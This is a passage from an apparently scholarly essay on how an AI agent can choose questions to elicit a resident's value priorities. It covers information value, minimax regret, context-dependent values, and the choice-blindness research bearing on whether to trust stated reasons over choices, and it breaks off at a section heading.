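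Filling in the missing answers contributed more to this than choosing good questions did. The test, like Liscio's, replayed answers that people had already given. It also measured how well survey answers could be predicted across a population, and a good guess based on a participant's neighbours may be of little use to an agent trying to learn how that particular person ranks her values. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) similarly reports that choosing diverse and representative questions helps substantially when researchers can put only ten to real people and have to simulate the answers to the rest.

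### Asking where an answer would change something

Given the null result, both the paper and Liscio's dissertation suggest other rules. An agent could begin with people whose points differ most from the average, or with people whose estimated rankings contain the most ties. Asking about ties is reasonable because each may be an undefined preference that a single answer could settle.

Counting ties would reorder the queue. The combined method gives the example participant only one tie, between cooperation and self-determination, so she would move towards the back. The person who gave everything to the municipality has ten tied pairs and would move from last to first. This order seems to make better use of questions, but nobody has yet tested the rule on the survey.

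Neither ties nor distances take account of what the ranking is for. If a municipality has to choose between two plans, some gaps in its knowledge matter and others do not. Decision theorists measure this with the expected value of information, which Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, apply to recommender systems. For each possible answer to a question, the agent works out the best recommendation it could then make. It averages the value of these recommendations, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the value of the best recommendation it could make without asking:

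EVOI(*q*) = Σ P(*r*) × V(*r*) − V₀, summed over all possible answers *r*,

where P(*r*) is the probability of answer *r*, V(*r*) is the expected value of the best recommendation after that answer, and V₀ is the expected value of the best one now.

Suppose the agent must recommend one of two solar parks for the example participant's village. The table shows invented scores, from 0 to 10, for how well each park would suit her.

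| | Cooperation matters most to her (80% likely) | Self-determination matters most to her (20% likely) |
|---|---|---|
| Park shared with neighbouring villages | 8 | 2 |
| Park run by her village alone | 5 | 9 |

Without asking, the agent expects 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8 points from the shared park and 5.8 from the village's own park, so it recommends sharing. If it asks which value comes first, it can recommend the better park in either case, which raises the expected score to 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.2, a gain of 1.4 points.

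Now suppose the agent also has no idea whether she puts nature above leadership, but the answer makes no difference to how well either park suits her, so asking has no value. An agent that chose questions only to reduce its uncertainty would still ask this one first, because the answer to a 50/50 question carries one bit of information and the answer to an 80/20 question only 0.72. Vendrov and colleagues make the same criticism of rules based on information gain, since often only a small part of what an agent could learn affects the decision.

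The expected value of information also indicates when to stop, since a question is worth asking only if its expected gain outweighs the person's effort in answering. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, gave language-model agents this rule for tasks such as booking flights and diagnosing illness. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when the penalty for interrupting was high. In the solar example, the agent should ask if the participant's effort is valued at less than 1.4 points, but someone still has to set that value.

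Minimax regret is a more cautious rule that doesn't use probabilities. Regret is what the person loses when the agent recommends an option that suits her less well than another, and the rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. She could lose 7 points (9 − 2) with the shared park if self-determination matters most to her, and 3 (8 − 5) with the village's own park if cooperation does. The agent would therefore recommend the village's own park, although the shared one has the higher expected score under the 80% estimate. Asking which value comes first would reduce the largest possible regret from 3 to 0, while asking about nature and leadership would leave it at 3.

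Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, turn this into a rule for choosing questions. The agent compares the option it would recommend now with the alternative it could most regret not choosing, then asks the question whose answer could most narrow the gap between them. *RIGA* (2023) describes the general procedure, in which the agent keeps asking until the largest possible regret falls below a set tolerance. With a tolerance above 3 points, the agent in the example would ask no questions.

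Braziunas and Boutilier tested their rule on simulated customers choosing a rental car with 26 attributes. The largest possible regret fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. Simple comparisons between two options, which are easier to answer than questions about numbers, accounted for much of the reduction in the first ten or so questions. Few residents would answer 40 questions about energy policy, but ranking five values is a much smaller problem, with only ten pairs to compare.

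An agent using either rule usually plans only one question ahead. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) points out that the agent can then miss two questions that are useless separately but valuable together. This may not matter much in practice. When Ding and colleagues let their system simulate several rounds ahead, it needed much more computation, but its predictions for the whole population hardly improved.

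A bigger obstacle is that the survey methods do not produce the inputs for these rules. A value ranking shows that cooperation comes before cost, but not how much more it matters or how certain the agent is. The energy survey also asked what people found important for future decisions, so there were no two parks to compare. Until a municipality has concrete plans, an agent may have to use a cruder rule, such as counting ties.

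### When people's answers shift

Most of these rules use a person's earlier answers to pick the next question, so an early answer that no longer holds can mislead the agent. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind this use of active learning: people's preferences stay stable during the questioning, the model has the right form to represent them, and the answers contain little noise.

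They doubt that moral judgments meet these conditions. In an earlier study, participants decided in ten daily sessions which of two patients should receive a kidney, with some comparisons repeated in every session. For certain comparisons, 10% to 18% of answers differed from that person's most frequent choice. Many participants also changed how much weight they gave to features such as a patient's dependents or years on the waiting list.

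Keswani and colleagues then simulated people who violate each assumption. Each simulated person answered up to 50 comparisons, and the researchers checked how well the learned model predicted that person's answers to 1,000 other comparisons. They compared two forms of active learning with choosing questions at random.

When a simulated person's priorities changed partway through a decision with five features to weigh, the better active learning method recovered and overtook random questions within about 20 comparisons. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 comparisons, both active learning methods often did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse, because they still relied on outdated answers. An agent estimating five values is closer to the five-feature case, but 20 comparisons is twice the number of pairs it has to order.

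Active learning also lost most of its advantage when the model badly misrepresented how people decide, for instance by leaving out features they cared about. The energy survey probably has this problem, because fairness is not among its five values. An agent could ask a resident who cares mostly about fairness many well-chosen questions and still misjudge her.

When answers were noisy, the better method still beat random questions if people had fixed priorities but made mistakes on close choices, but it had almost no advantage if their priorities varied from one question to the next. An agent would find it hard to tell these cases apart without repeating some questions, which would use up some of the patience it was trying to save by choosing questions carefully.

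These are simulations, and they concern choices between cases. Keswani and colleagues note that values are generally thought to be more stable than the judgments people make when applying them. But an agent that estimates values from choices has to work from those judgments. The researchers suggest giving recent answers more weight or ignoring the first few, although this requires knowing in advance that early answers are unreliable.

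### Letting a language model decide what to ask

A designer could also let the language model judge which question to ask next, instead of using a formula. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, argue that something like this is needed when a conversation has no fixed decision at the end. A recruiter could learn one bit of information by asking either whether a candidate would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea, but only the answer about relocating is likely to matter.

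They tested how consistent such judgments are by asking 11 open-weight models whether a given argument was worth pursuing for a given topic. The models' ratings agreed only moderately, with most correlations between 0.20 and 0.60. All 11 rated an argument about multi-party systems as worth pursuing when that was the topic. When the topic was opposing collectivism, three models rated the same argument at 0.97 or higher, while the three Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, rated it at or near zero.

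These differences added up over a simulated interview about controversial topics. At each of 100 steps, a model picked one of seven possible views to ask about, and a coin toss decided whether the respondent held it. Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, covered 23 topics on average, compared with 45 for Qwen2.5-14B and 33 for random selection. Two agents with identical instructions could therefore learn different things about the same resident, because one might ask about a few values in depth while the other asks briefly about many. The models tested were small and well behind the best of late 2026, which may agree more with each other.

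The models also tended to give high scores to views that closely resembled one the respondent had already confirmed. Qwen2.5-14B gave such views an average score of 0.90 when it could not see the earlier conversation and 0.89 when it could. Seeing the conversation made a clear difference only when the prompt also stated that repeated information was less valuable, in which case it lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.26. Two smaller models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, did not lower their scores even with that statement in the prompt. An agent interviewing the example participant could therefore ask about cooperation again just after she had confirmed that cooperation was what she meant.

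## Asking how priorities depend on context

The first of the three kinds of question Liscio proposed is about context. Answering it is worth a person's time only if people rank the same values differently enough across situations to change an estimate. Psychologists have measured this, and their results seem at first to conflict.

### How much priorities change between situations

Daniel, Schiefer and Knafo (2012), in *One and Not the Same*, had about 2,000 adolescents in Israel and Germany rate the same 12 items once as a family member, once as a student, and once as an Israeli or a German. One item was "as a student, it is important to me to be creative". The items covered four of Schwartz's values, namely achievement, benevolence, conformity and self-direction. Correlations between ratings of the same value in two contexts ranged from 0.21 to 0.60. An adolescent who cared more than others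 about politeness at home usually cared more about it at school too, but there were many exceptions.

These correlations compare adolescents with one another, but an agent needs to know how each person orders their own values. Correlations between contexts can be high even when that order changes. Suppose pupils typically rate achievement 5 at school and 3 at home, and benevolence 4 at school and 5 at home, with small personal differences that stay the same. The correlations would be perfect, yet most pupils would rank achievement above benevolence at school and below it at home. Earlier work by Daniel and Knafo found a shift of roughly this kind. People considered achievement important and benevolence less so in their role as students, but emphasized benevolence, conformity and tradition as family members. An agent could learn such shared shifts from a group and save its questions for the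 shifts particular to each person.

Some groups' priorities shift between contexts in ways an agent would be unlikely to guess. In a second study, minority adolescents also rated their values as members of their ethnic group. Among those in Germany whose families came from Turkey or the former Soviet Union, conformity and self-direction in the ethnic context each correlated negatively with the same value in the other contexts (−0.23 to −0.41). Daniel and colleagues suggest that these adolescents saw conforming to their ethnic culture as an act of independence. Minority adolescents in Israel did not show these negative correlations.

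Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, including Schwartz, found similar evidence in everyday behaviour. In *Testing the circular structure and importance hierarchy of value states* (2018), they asked 374 people during their daily lives which values mattered in what they were doing, and collected answers about 13,873 acts. The order of values in the moment differed substantially from people's general order. The researchers concluded that the momentary order depends more on the situation than on general priorities.

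On the other side, Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years. They compared each person's order of nine values in 2008 with their order in 2020, and found an average correlation of 0.61 and a median of 0.70. Even a pandemic, Liscio's example of a context that changes priorities, may have little effect on broad values. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports almost no change in average importance between two survey waves, and correlations of 0.71 to 0.78.

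Some of this stability comes from priorities that most people share. Most people rank benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' rankings tend to correlate. *Stability and change of basic personal values* (2025) reports a three-year stability of 0.66 for adolescents' whole profiles and 0.45 for the part distinctive to each adolescent.

The findings are compatible because the researchers varied different things. The Dutch panel answered the same general questions in every wave, while Daniel and colleagues asked about different roles on the same day. Someone can give the same general answers for 12 years and still put different values first at work and at home. A general ranking is therefore a reasonable first guess about a new context, though it may be more reliable for the values at the top than for those at the bottom. In a study of 2,875 Australian adults,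 *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) found that the values people considered more important tended to be more stable over two years, but they did not compare contexts.

Noise makes it harder to tell whether context changes people's priorities. When 48 adolescents repeated Daniel's questionnaire after 24 days, their two sets of answers for the *same* contexts correlated at only 0.49. The average correlation between different contexts was similar, at 0.42 in Israel and 0.52 in Germany. Daniel and colleagues reply that the adolescents rated all the contexts in one sitting, could remember their earlier answers, and still chose to answer differently. That is a fair point, but a different ranking in a different context is not enough to show that the context caused the difference.

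### Finding the values that belong to a context

A new context can also bring in new values. In *What Values should an Agent Align with?*, Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues developed Axies, a method for listing the values that matter in a particular context. Annotators read written opinions about that context, one at a time, and note the values behind them. Software selects each opinion to be as different as possible from those already shown and from the values the annotator has already noted, so a small sample covers a wide range of views. Once new opinions stop yielding new values, the annotators combine their lists and decide whether to merge each pair of values, starting with the most similar.

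Two groups of three annotators applied Axies to about 59,000 Dutch opinions on lifting COVID-19 measures and to the 3,221 usable opinions from the energy survey. Each annotator read for a little over an hour per context, and each group then took nearly two hours to agree on a list. The two energy lists contain 14 and 13 values, and both include some form of fairness, which the later list of five values does not.

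Two policy experts rated how much it would help a policy-maker to know citizens' preferences about each value, without knowing which list the value came from. For energy policy, they rated the energy values well above both the COVID-19 values and Schwartz's ten general values (Cliff's delta of 0.85 and 0.92, where 1 would mean that every energy value scored higher than every value on the other list). Another group of 72 crowd workers judged how clear the values were and used the lists to label opinions. They found the energy values less clear than Schwartz's, but they applied the Axies values more often and agreed about them more. Agreement was low with every list. Two experts, both graduate students, are a very small sample, but the result supports asking a resident about landscape preservation instead of universalism.

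It also limits what an agent can compare. If a resident ranks mental health first for COVID-19 rules and landscape first for energy policy, she hasn't reordered anything, because each value belongs to only one of the lists. Only shared values, such as fairness, can be compared directly, and even their meaning may change. *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (Osman and d'Inverno, 2024) describes an app through which neighbours help one another. A community of single mothers understood fairness as not asking for more help than you give. For a community supporting older people, who mostly receive help, fairness meant dividing the work equally among the volunteers. An agent should therefore find out what fairness means to a person in the new situation before asking where it ranks.

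### Two ways to represent context

The simplest approach is to keep a separate ranking for each context. Osman and d'Inverno do this with importance scores, which a person or community can set for one context independently of their general scores. Separate rankings are easy to explain and correct. But an agent that has learned how someone ranks values for solar parks has to start again for wind farms.

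Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose computing the weights of the values from features of the context. For a particular person, the score of an option *e* in a context *c* is

A(*c*, *e*) = Σ *w*(*v*, *c*) × *g*(*v*, *e*), summed over all values *v*,

where *g*(*v*, *e*) is how well the option serves a value and *w*(*v*, *c*) is the weight the person gives that value in that context. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Everyone in a society shares the same *g*, while the weights are personal.

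The participant in the running example gave both cooperation and self-determination as reasons. Suppose her village can run an energy project alone or jointly with its neighbours. The numbers below are invented.

| | Cooperation | Self-determination | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well a joint project serves the value | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| How well a village-run project serves it | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
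| Her weights for a small solar park | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Her weights for a large wind farm | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

For the solar park, the joint project scores 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.50 and the village-run project scores 0.68, so she would want the village to run it. For the wind farm, the joint project scores 0.72 and the village-run project 0.43, so she would want to share it. An agent that ignored context might average the two cases and report that cooperation and self-determination matter about equally to her, which isn't true for either project.

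The agent can treat size as a feature that runs from 0 (the solar park) to 1 (the wind farm) and assume that her weights change linearly between them. For a medium-sized project, at 0.5, the weights are then 0.35, 0.40 and 0.25. Self-determination still ranks first, but the joint project scores higher (0.61 against 0.56) because it also does better on cost. The main advantage of using features is that the agent can make a prediction about a project it never asked about. This is also the main risk, because the linear change is a guess, and she may care only about whether the turbines are visible from the next village.

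To learn the weights, the agent would need examples in which the person compares two options in a known context. Experts would separately judge which options serve which values better. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues propose giving priority to fitting the experts' judgements, then looking for the personal weights that best explain the person's comparisons. They warn that a flexible model might assign someone different priorities at 9:00 and at 9:01, and suggest limiting the number of contexts that can change the weights, for example by grouping similar ones or using explicit rules. The resident can also read a rule such as "if other villages can see it, cooperation comes first" and object to it. They leave building and testing the design to future work.

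### Finding the feature that matters

An energy project has many features, such as its size, its owner, its price and its distance from the nearest house, and an agent can't ask about them all. Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2022) worked on the same problem for moral judgements in *ClarifyDelphi*. They started with Delphi, a language model that labels short descriptions of actions as bad, okay or good, and trained a second model to generate questions about context missing from the descriptions.

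In the paper's example, someone offers another person a cup of coffee, which is normally a nice thing to do. The question model asks a question such as "Who did you offer it to?" An answer model then invents two answers, one that supports the usual judgement (a colleague) and one that undermines it (a toddler). Another model merges each answer with the original description, and Delphi judges both versions. The further apart the two judgements are, the larger the reward for the question. "When did you offer it?" gets a small reward because the answers barely affect the judgement. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, the question model learns to ask questions whose answers change the judgement more.

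Pyatkin and colleagues tested their system on 500 situations, and human raters found more of its questions relevant and informative than those of simpler systems. They also asked five people to write a question for each of 6,425 situations. In only 10% of the situations did more than one person write exactly the same question, which suggests there is rarely a single right thing to ask. Machine-written questions whose answers could push the judgement either way most often began with "why".

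An agent could adapt this to value rankings by replacing Delphi's judgement with its own estimate of which value comes first. Suppose it predicts an 80% probability that the participant puts self-determination above cooperation if a project affects only her village, and a 20% probability if it affects four villages. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, the measure of difference that Pyatkin and colleagues used, is then 0.28 bits on a scale from 0 to 1. If the probability is 62% for a project built next year and 58% for one built in three years, the divergence is about 0.001 bits. The agent should therefore ask who is affected and not ask when the project will be built.

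However, the measure doesn't account for how likely each answer is, so a question can score highly because of an improbable answer, such as that the person being offered coffee is a toddler. An agent could combine the measure with the expected value of information, which weights answers by their probability. Pyatkin and colleagues also rewarded questions for changing Delphi's verdict rather than a particular person's, and a feature that changes one resident's priorities may not affect her neighbour's.

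In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) let people supply the contexts as well as the values. In their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, a chatbot helps each participant describe a value and the kind of situation in which it applies. Other participants then read three short generated stories about someone who moves from one value to another in that situation, and say whether the person became wiser or answer "not sure". Each vote forms an arrow between two values for that context, and the arrows together make up the moral graph. The votes of a representative sample of Americans produced a graph with only one small cycle, a loop in which each value is judged wiser than the one before it and the first is judged wiser than the final one.

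The link between value and context is more useful than the vote when estimating one person's ranking, because a resident may think that cooperation is the wiser value and still put self-determination first. The stories also aren't neutral, because the researchers wrote the instructions so that each story would suggest an improvement. An agent using this technique would have to tell two versions of the story, one about a villager who comes to prefer sharing the wind farm and one about a villager who comes to prefer keeping it local.

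In *An Anthropologist LLM to Elicit Users' Moral Preferences Through Role-Play*, De Ninno, Inverardi and Belotti (2025) had ten players, in two groups, role-play scenarios about digital privacy. In one scenario, players decided whether to give personal details to a "ministry" that offered a prize and might be a scam. They kept diaries during the game and afterwards compared their decisions with real experiences. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then predicted each player's answers to ten new yes-or-no questions.

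The model predicted 80% of the answers correctly when it had the full record and some guidance from anthropology on how to read it, and 63% when it had the same guidance but only a yes-or-no version of the players' choices. The surrounding story seems to help, but the full record also contained far more information of every kind, including the players' accounts of their own habits, and there were only 100 answers to predict. The game sessions took 84 and 126 minutes. Few residents would give a municipality that much time, but an agent could use a short scene for the one or two features that seem to matter most.

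### Questions for the energy survey

A good first question to the participant in the running example would repeat her two justifications without suggesting which feature of a project affects her priorities: "Are there projects where it matters more that your village decides, and others where it matters more that everyone is involved?" If she says that it depends on the project's size, the agent can ask about a specific case: "Suppose three villages could see the turbines. Who should decide then, and why?" The agent asks for her reason because she may care about the view, the noise or the money, and each of these concerns would apply to different projects.

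Small changes in wording can spoil such a question.

| Question | Problem |
|---|---|
| "Do your values depend on the context?" | Almost anyone would say yes, and the agent learns nothing about which feature matters. |
| "Wouldn't you want to work together if your neighbours had to look at the turbines?" | It suggests the answer. |
| "What if the subsidy ended, storage became cheaper and the next village objected?" | If her ranking changes, the agent can't tell which of the three changes was responsible. |
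| "Would your village still come first during a national blackout?" | She has probably never thought about it, and no decision in the survey depends on it. |

Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent suggestive wording by telling their question writers to avoid yes-or-no questions where possible, since "Do you intend to give it to a kid?" reveals what the questioner is thinking. Open questions take the resident more effort to answer, so an agent might start with one and then use simpler comparisons to check what it has understood.

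According to Liscio, people's priorities can also change with who they are talking to, as well as with their situation and location. A resident may sincerely emphasise cooperation to an agent that works for the municipality and self-determination to her neighbours.

### How context questions fail

An agent can easily define more contexts than its data can support. Three yes-or-no features give eight contexts, and ten pairs of values in each make 80 comparisons. Computing weights from features reduces the number of questions but not the risk of inferring too much from a few answers. The typical sign of this problem is an estimate that changes a lot when the agent leaves out one answer, or that reverses because of a detail the resident calls irrelevant.

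Inconsistent answers make this worse. Suppose someone departs from her usual answer 15% of the time, as people did on some of the kidney comparisons Keswani and colleagues describe. Even if her priorities did not depend on context, she would give different answers to the same pair in two contexts about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.255). Over ten pairs, the agent would wrongly infer two or three context effects. It can check for this by repeating a few questions within one context. If her answers vary as much there as between contexts, it should drop the feature. Asking for the most and least important value in a small set may also reduce the noise, since *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* reports that such answers are more consistent than full rankings.

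People may also misjudge their priorities in hypothetical contexts. In the role-playing study, one player was very suspicious of a scam that resembled one from real life, but less cautious in unfamiliar situations. Similarly, someone who has never lived near a wind farm may be bad at predicting how she would feel about one, and may form a preference only because the agent asked. Signs of this are that she can't give a reason or an example, or that her answer changes when the agent describes the same project in other words. The agent could ask about the closest thing she has experienced, such as a new road or a mobile phone mast. It should also record her answer about the wind farm as hypothetical, so that a later answer about a real plan can replace it.

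The hardest failure to detect is using context to excuse a contradiction. Suppose the participant says that villages should always decide for themselves, and the agent points out that she gave 30 points to the municipality. "That's different," she says, "that was about large projects." If the agent adds project size as a feature, the contradiction disappears. But the agent could remove *any* contradiction this way, because two situations always differ in some way. An estimate that fits every past answer may do so only because it has a separate context for each one.

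She may also be right. The minority adolescents in Germany would have looked inconsistent to anyone who didn't know which context they were answering for, but their answers followed a pattern. The agent can find out whether she is right only by using the feature to predict something new. If size explains her answers, she should also want the municipality involved in a large battery site, so the agent should write down that prediction before asking her about the battery. The agent has reason to doubt her explanation if she mentioned the feature only after hearing about the conflict, and more reason if the prediction fails and she offers another exception. It should then keep the contradiction on record instead of adding another context to explain it.

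## Asking how far choices should outweigh justifications

When a person's choices suggest one ranking of her values and her justifications suggest another, an agent has to decide how much to rely on each. In the energy survey, Liscio and colleagues always prioritized the justifications. Liscio's dissertation proposes letting stakeholders set the balance themselves. That proposal makes sense only if the right balance differs between people or decisions, and if people can tell the agent what it is.

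### The case for justifications

The survey methods rest on Samuel Scheffler's account of valuing, which holds that valuing something involves seeing it as a source of reasons and considering those reasons when deciding what to do. This differs from treating valuing as a way of desiring, as some philosophers do, because a resident can value the mayor's leadership skills without wanting them for herself. Someone who values privacy will consider how a proposal affects privacy wherever that is relevant. Liscio and colleagues add their own claim that if a person's choice came from this kind of deliberation, the values behind it should appear in her explanation.

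The participant in the running example may not meet that condition. She may have thought hard about energy policy, or she may have divided her 100 points in half a minute and come up with reasons when prompted in the survey. In the second case, Scheffler's account gives an agent no grounds for trusting her stated reasons over her points.

Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that some psychologists think moral choices come mostly from intuition. They reply that they focus on deliberation to support public participation and make it more legitimate, not to model how individuals reach moral decisions. Giving justifications priority over choices is therefore partly a political decision. A municipality could reasonably promise to go by the reasons residents give, whether or not those reasons caused their choices.

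There is also a more technical argument against relying on choices alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair: a set of goals, and a way of turning goals into actions that includes all of her biases. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose a resident always gives most of her points to the residents' option. At least three explanations fit:

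- She wants that option and chooses well.
- She wants nothing in particular and chooses out of habit.
- She wants the opposite and always picks what is worst by her own standards.

All three predict the same behaviour, so watching her make more choices will never separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the silly explanations are no more complicated than the reasonable ones, so simplicity can't rule them out either. A computer program that describes a person needs only a few extra instructions to reverse both her goals and her way of pursuing them. The explanations that people find reasonable are probably longer, because they have to specify every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and a full explanation would also have to specify that this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

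An agent therefore needs some assumption about how people go wrong, and it can't learn that assumption from behaviour. Liscio and colleagues cite this result and respond by adding written reasons, but writing a reason is behaviour too. "Our village should decide for itself" helps the agent only if it assumes that the person who wrote it means it and knows what motivated her. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against simply adopting people's accounts of themselves, since people judge their own values differently depending on the order of the questions and overlook their own biases. Their result shows that an agent must assume something about how choices and reasons relate to values, but it doesn't show that either is better evidence.

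### The case for choices

People often fail to act on the values they profess. Liscio and colleagues list this value-action gap among the causes of genuine conflict between someone's points and her reasons. According to *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), psychologists have tried various methods to close the gap, while economists have often dismissed stated preferences altogether and looked at what people buy.

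This argument is strongest when people give something up to make a choice. The owner of the solar panels spent her own money on them. In the energy survey, someone who gave 40 points to the residents' option gave up nothing and committed nobody to anything. The points are statements made in numbers instead of words, so the value-action gap gives an agent little reason to prefer them to the justifications. Choices that involve a sacrifice can also mislead because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, someone who fails to reach a goal within her power did not necessarily want to fail.

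Another argument for giving choices more weight than justifications is that people may not know why they choose as they do. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what drives most of their choices, and that their explanations are mostly guesses made afterwards. If so, an agent that reads justifications learns which reasons people find plausible, but little about their priorities.

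*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine features such as size or quality of the plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each feature, and the researchers estimated the same weights from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes, and only three had guessed as high as 0.80.

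Participants who relied on a single feature had an easy task, but the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 without them. The participants also knew more about how they had chosen than other people could work out from seeing all their choices, even with a bonus for accuracy. Participants' own reports explained twice as much of the variation in the estimated weights for homes as the other people's descriptions did, and five times as much for films. This gives an agent a reason to ask the person herself, whereas the evaluation of the energy survey relied on outside judges.

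The conditions in these studies favoured self-knowledge. The researchers named every feature in a table and told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Neither was true of the energy survey, whose participants divided their points only once. The researchers also treated the weights estimated from choices as the truth, so the studies show that people can describe their choices accurately, but not what an agent should do when choices and reasons conflict.

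### Defending choices that people did not make

Experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that a researcher has changed their choice, provide evidence against relying on justifications. In the original experiment, by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive face in each. The experimenter then handed them the photograph they had picked and asked them to explain their choice, but for three pairs used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that participants noticed only 13% of these swaps immediately, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 70% remained undetected after the experiment. According to *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice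 Blindness*, the reasons people gave for faces they had rejected did not differ significantly from their reasons for real choices in features such as certainty, detail and emotion.

Hall and colleagues tried the same thing with moral opinions, which are closer to what an agent would ask about. They stopped 160 people in a park and had them rate statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"). A slip of paper then came off the first page without the participants noticing, reversing the meaning of two statements but leaving the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government monitoring of email should be forbidden now appeared to agree that it should be permitted.

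When the researchers asked people to explain their ratings, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own opinion. A majority (53%) then argued for the opposite of their original rating, as judged unanimously by three raters. Even when people had chosen an end of the scale, they missed about a third of the reversals. People who considered their moral opinions strong were no better at noticing the reversals.

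Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that people are as blind as this suggests. They had 41 participants choose between photographs on a screen and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. After learning about the manipulation, they picked out 84% of the swapped pairs, including most of those they had let pass. Their pupils also widened more after unreported swaps than after ordinary trials. Of the ten people who never objected during the experiment, nine said afterwards that they had thought the swaps were part of it, and eight said they had made up reasons for the picture on the screen.

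Swapped photographs on a screen may be easier to spot than a reversed statement on one's own survey form, so this doesn't fully explain the earlier results. Even so, if an agent records a choice wrongly, people may justify the mistake, either because they don't notice it or because they notice but say nothing and go along with the agent. An agent should therefore collect reasons when people choose. If it has to ask later, it should check that the record is right before asking why.

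These experiments are a weak argument for relying on choices, though. The people in the park had marked their own opinions and moments later defended the opposite, which casts as much doubt on what they marked as on their defence.

### One rule or a weight for each person

Scheffler's account would support always giving justifications more weight than choices, at least for choices that people have thought about. Nisbett and Wilson's claim would support the opposite rule if it were true of everyone. The value-action gap suggests varying the weights by decision and giving choices more weight when they require a sacrifice.

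The best evidence for setting the weight separately for each person comes from Morris and colleagues. Their participants' average scores were high, but some people described their choices almost perfectly and others did worse than chance. Some of this spread is probably noise, because each person's score rests on only nine features. But if much of it is real, any fixed rule will be wrong for many people.

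The same study suggests that a person can't simply tell the agent which group she belongs to. Morris and colleagues measured reasoning ability, attention, experience with the kind of choice, and how much insight people felt they had into themselves. None of these reliably predicted accuracy. If a resident says "Go by my reasons, I know why I chose," her feeling of insight appears to be a poor guide to whether she does know.

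### What a choice weight would do

Suppose the agent asks for a number anyway. The choice weight *w* runs from 0 to 1 and determines how much the estimate relies on choices, with the rest left to justifications. The simplest way to use it is a weighted average for each value *v*:

score(*v*) = *w* × C(*v*) + (1 − *w*) × J(*v*),

where C is the value's score from choices and J its score from justifications. Liscio gives no formula for the balance, so this is only an illustration. With *w* = 1 the ranking comes from choices alone, and with *w* = 0 from justifications alone. A weight just below 1 uses justifications only to break ties.

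The agent has to put the two scores on the same scale before it can average them. In the running example, the participant's points give scores between 70 and 100, while her justifications mention cooperation and self-determination once each. Two common methods are to rescale each set of scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, or to divide each score by the total for its set.

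| Value | Points | Choices, from 0 to 1 | Choices, as shares | Justifications, from 0 to 1 | Justifications, as shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Nature and landscape | 90 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Leadership | 80 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Self-determination | 70 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.50 |

On the scale from 0 to 1, cost-effectiveness scores *w* and cooperation scores 0.33*w* + (1 − *w*), so cost-effectiveness ranks higher when *w* exceeds 0.60. With shares, *w* must exceed about 0.91.

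Suppose the participant says that her choices should count for 70%. On the first scale, her ranking becomes cost-effectiveness ≻ cooperation ≻ nature ≻ self-determination ≻ leadership. With shares, it becomes cooperation ≻ self-determination ≻ cost-effectiveness ≻ nature ≻ leadership. Her points, reasons and weight are the same in both cases, but the agent reports a different top priority.

The results differ because her choice scores are close together. Stretching them turns a gap of 30 points into the largest possible difference, while converting them to shares leaves them between 0.17 and 0.24, so a single mention easily outweighs them. Most of each score consists of 70 points that all five values have in common. If the agent subtracted those points before calculating the shares, the threshold would fall from 0.91 to about 0.64.

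A number from a stakeholder therefore means little on its own. She can't know how the agent scales the scores, and she has no reason to care. The agent could pick a scale and explain it, but its question would then be about arithmetic rather than her priorities.

### Better questions than a number

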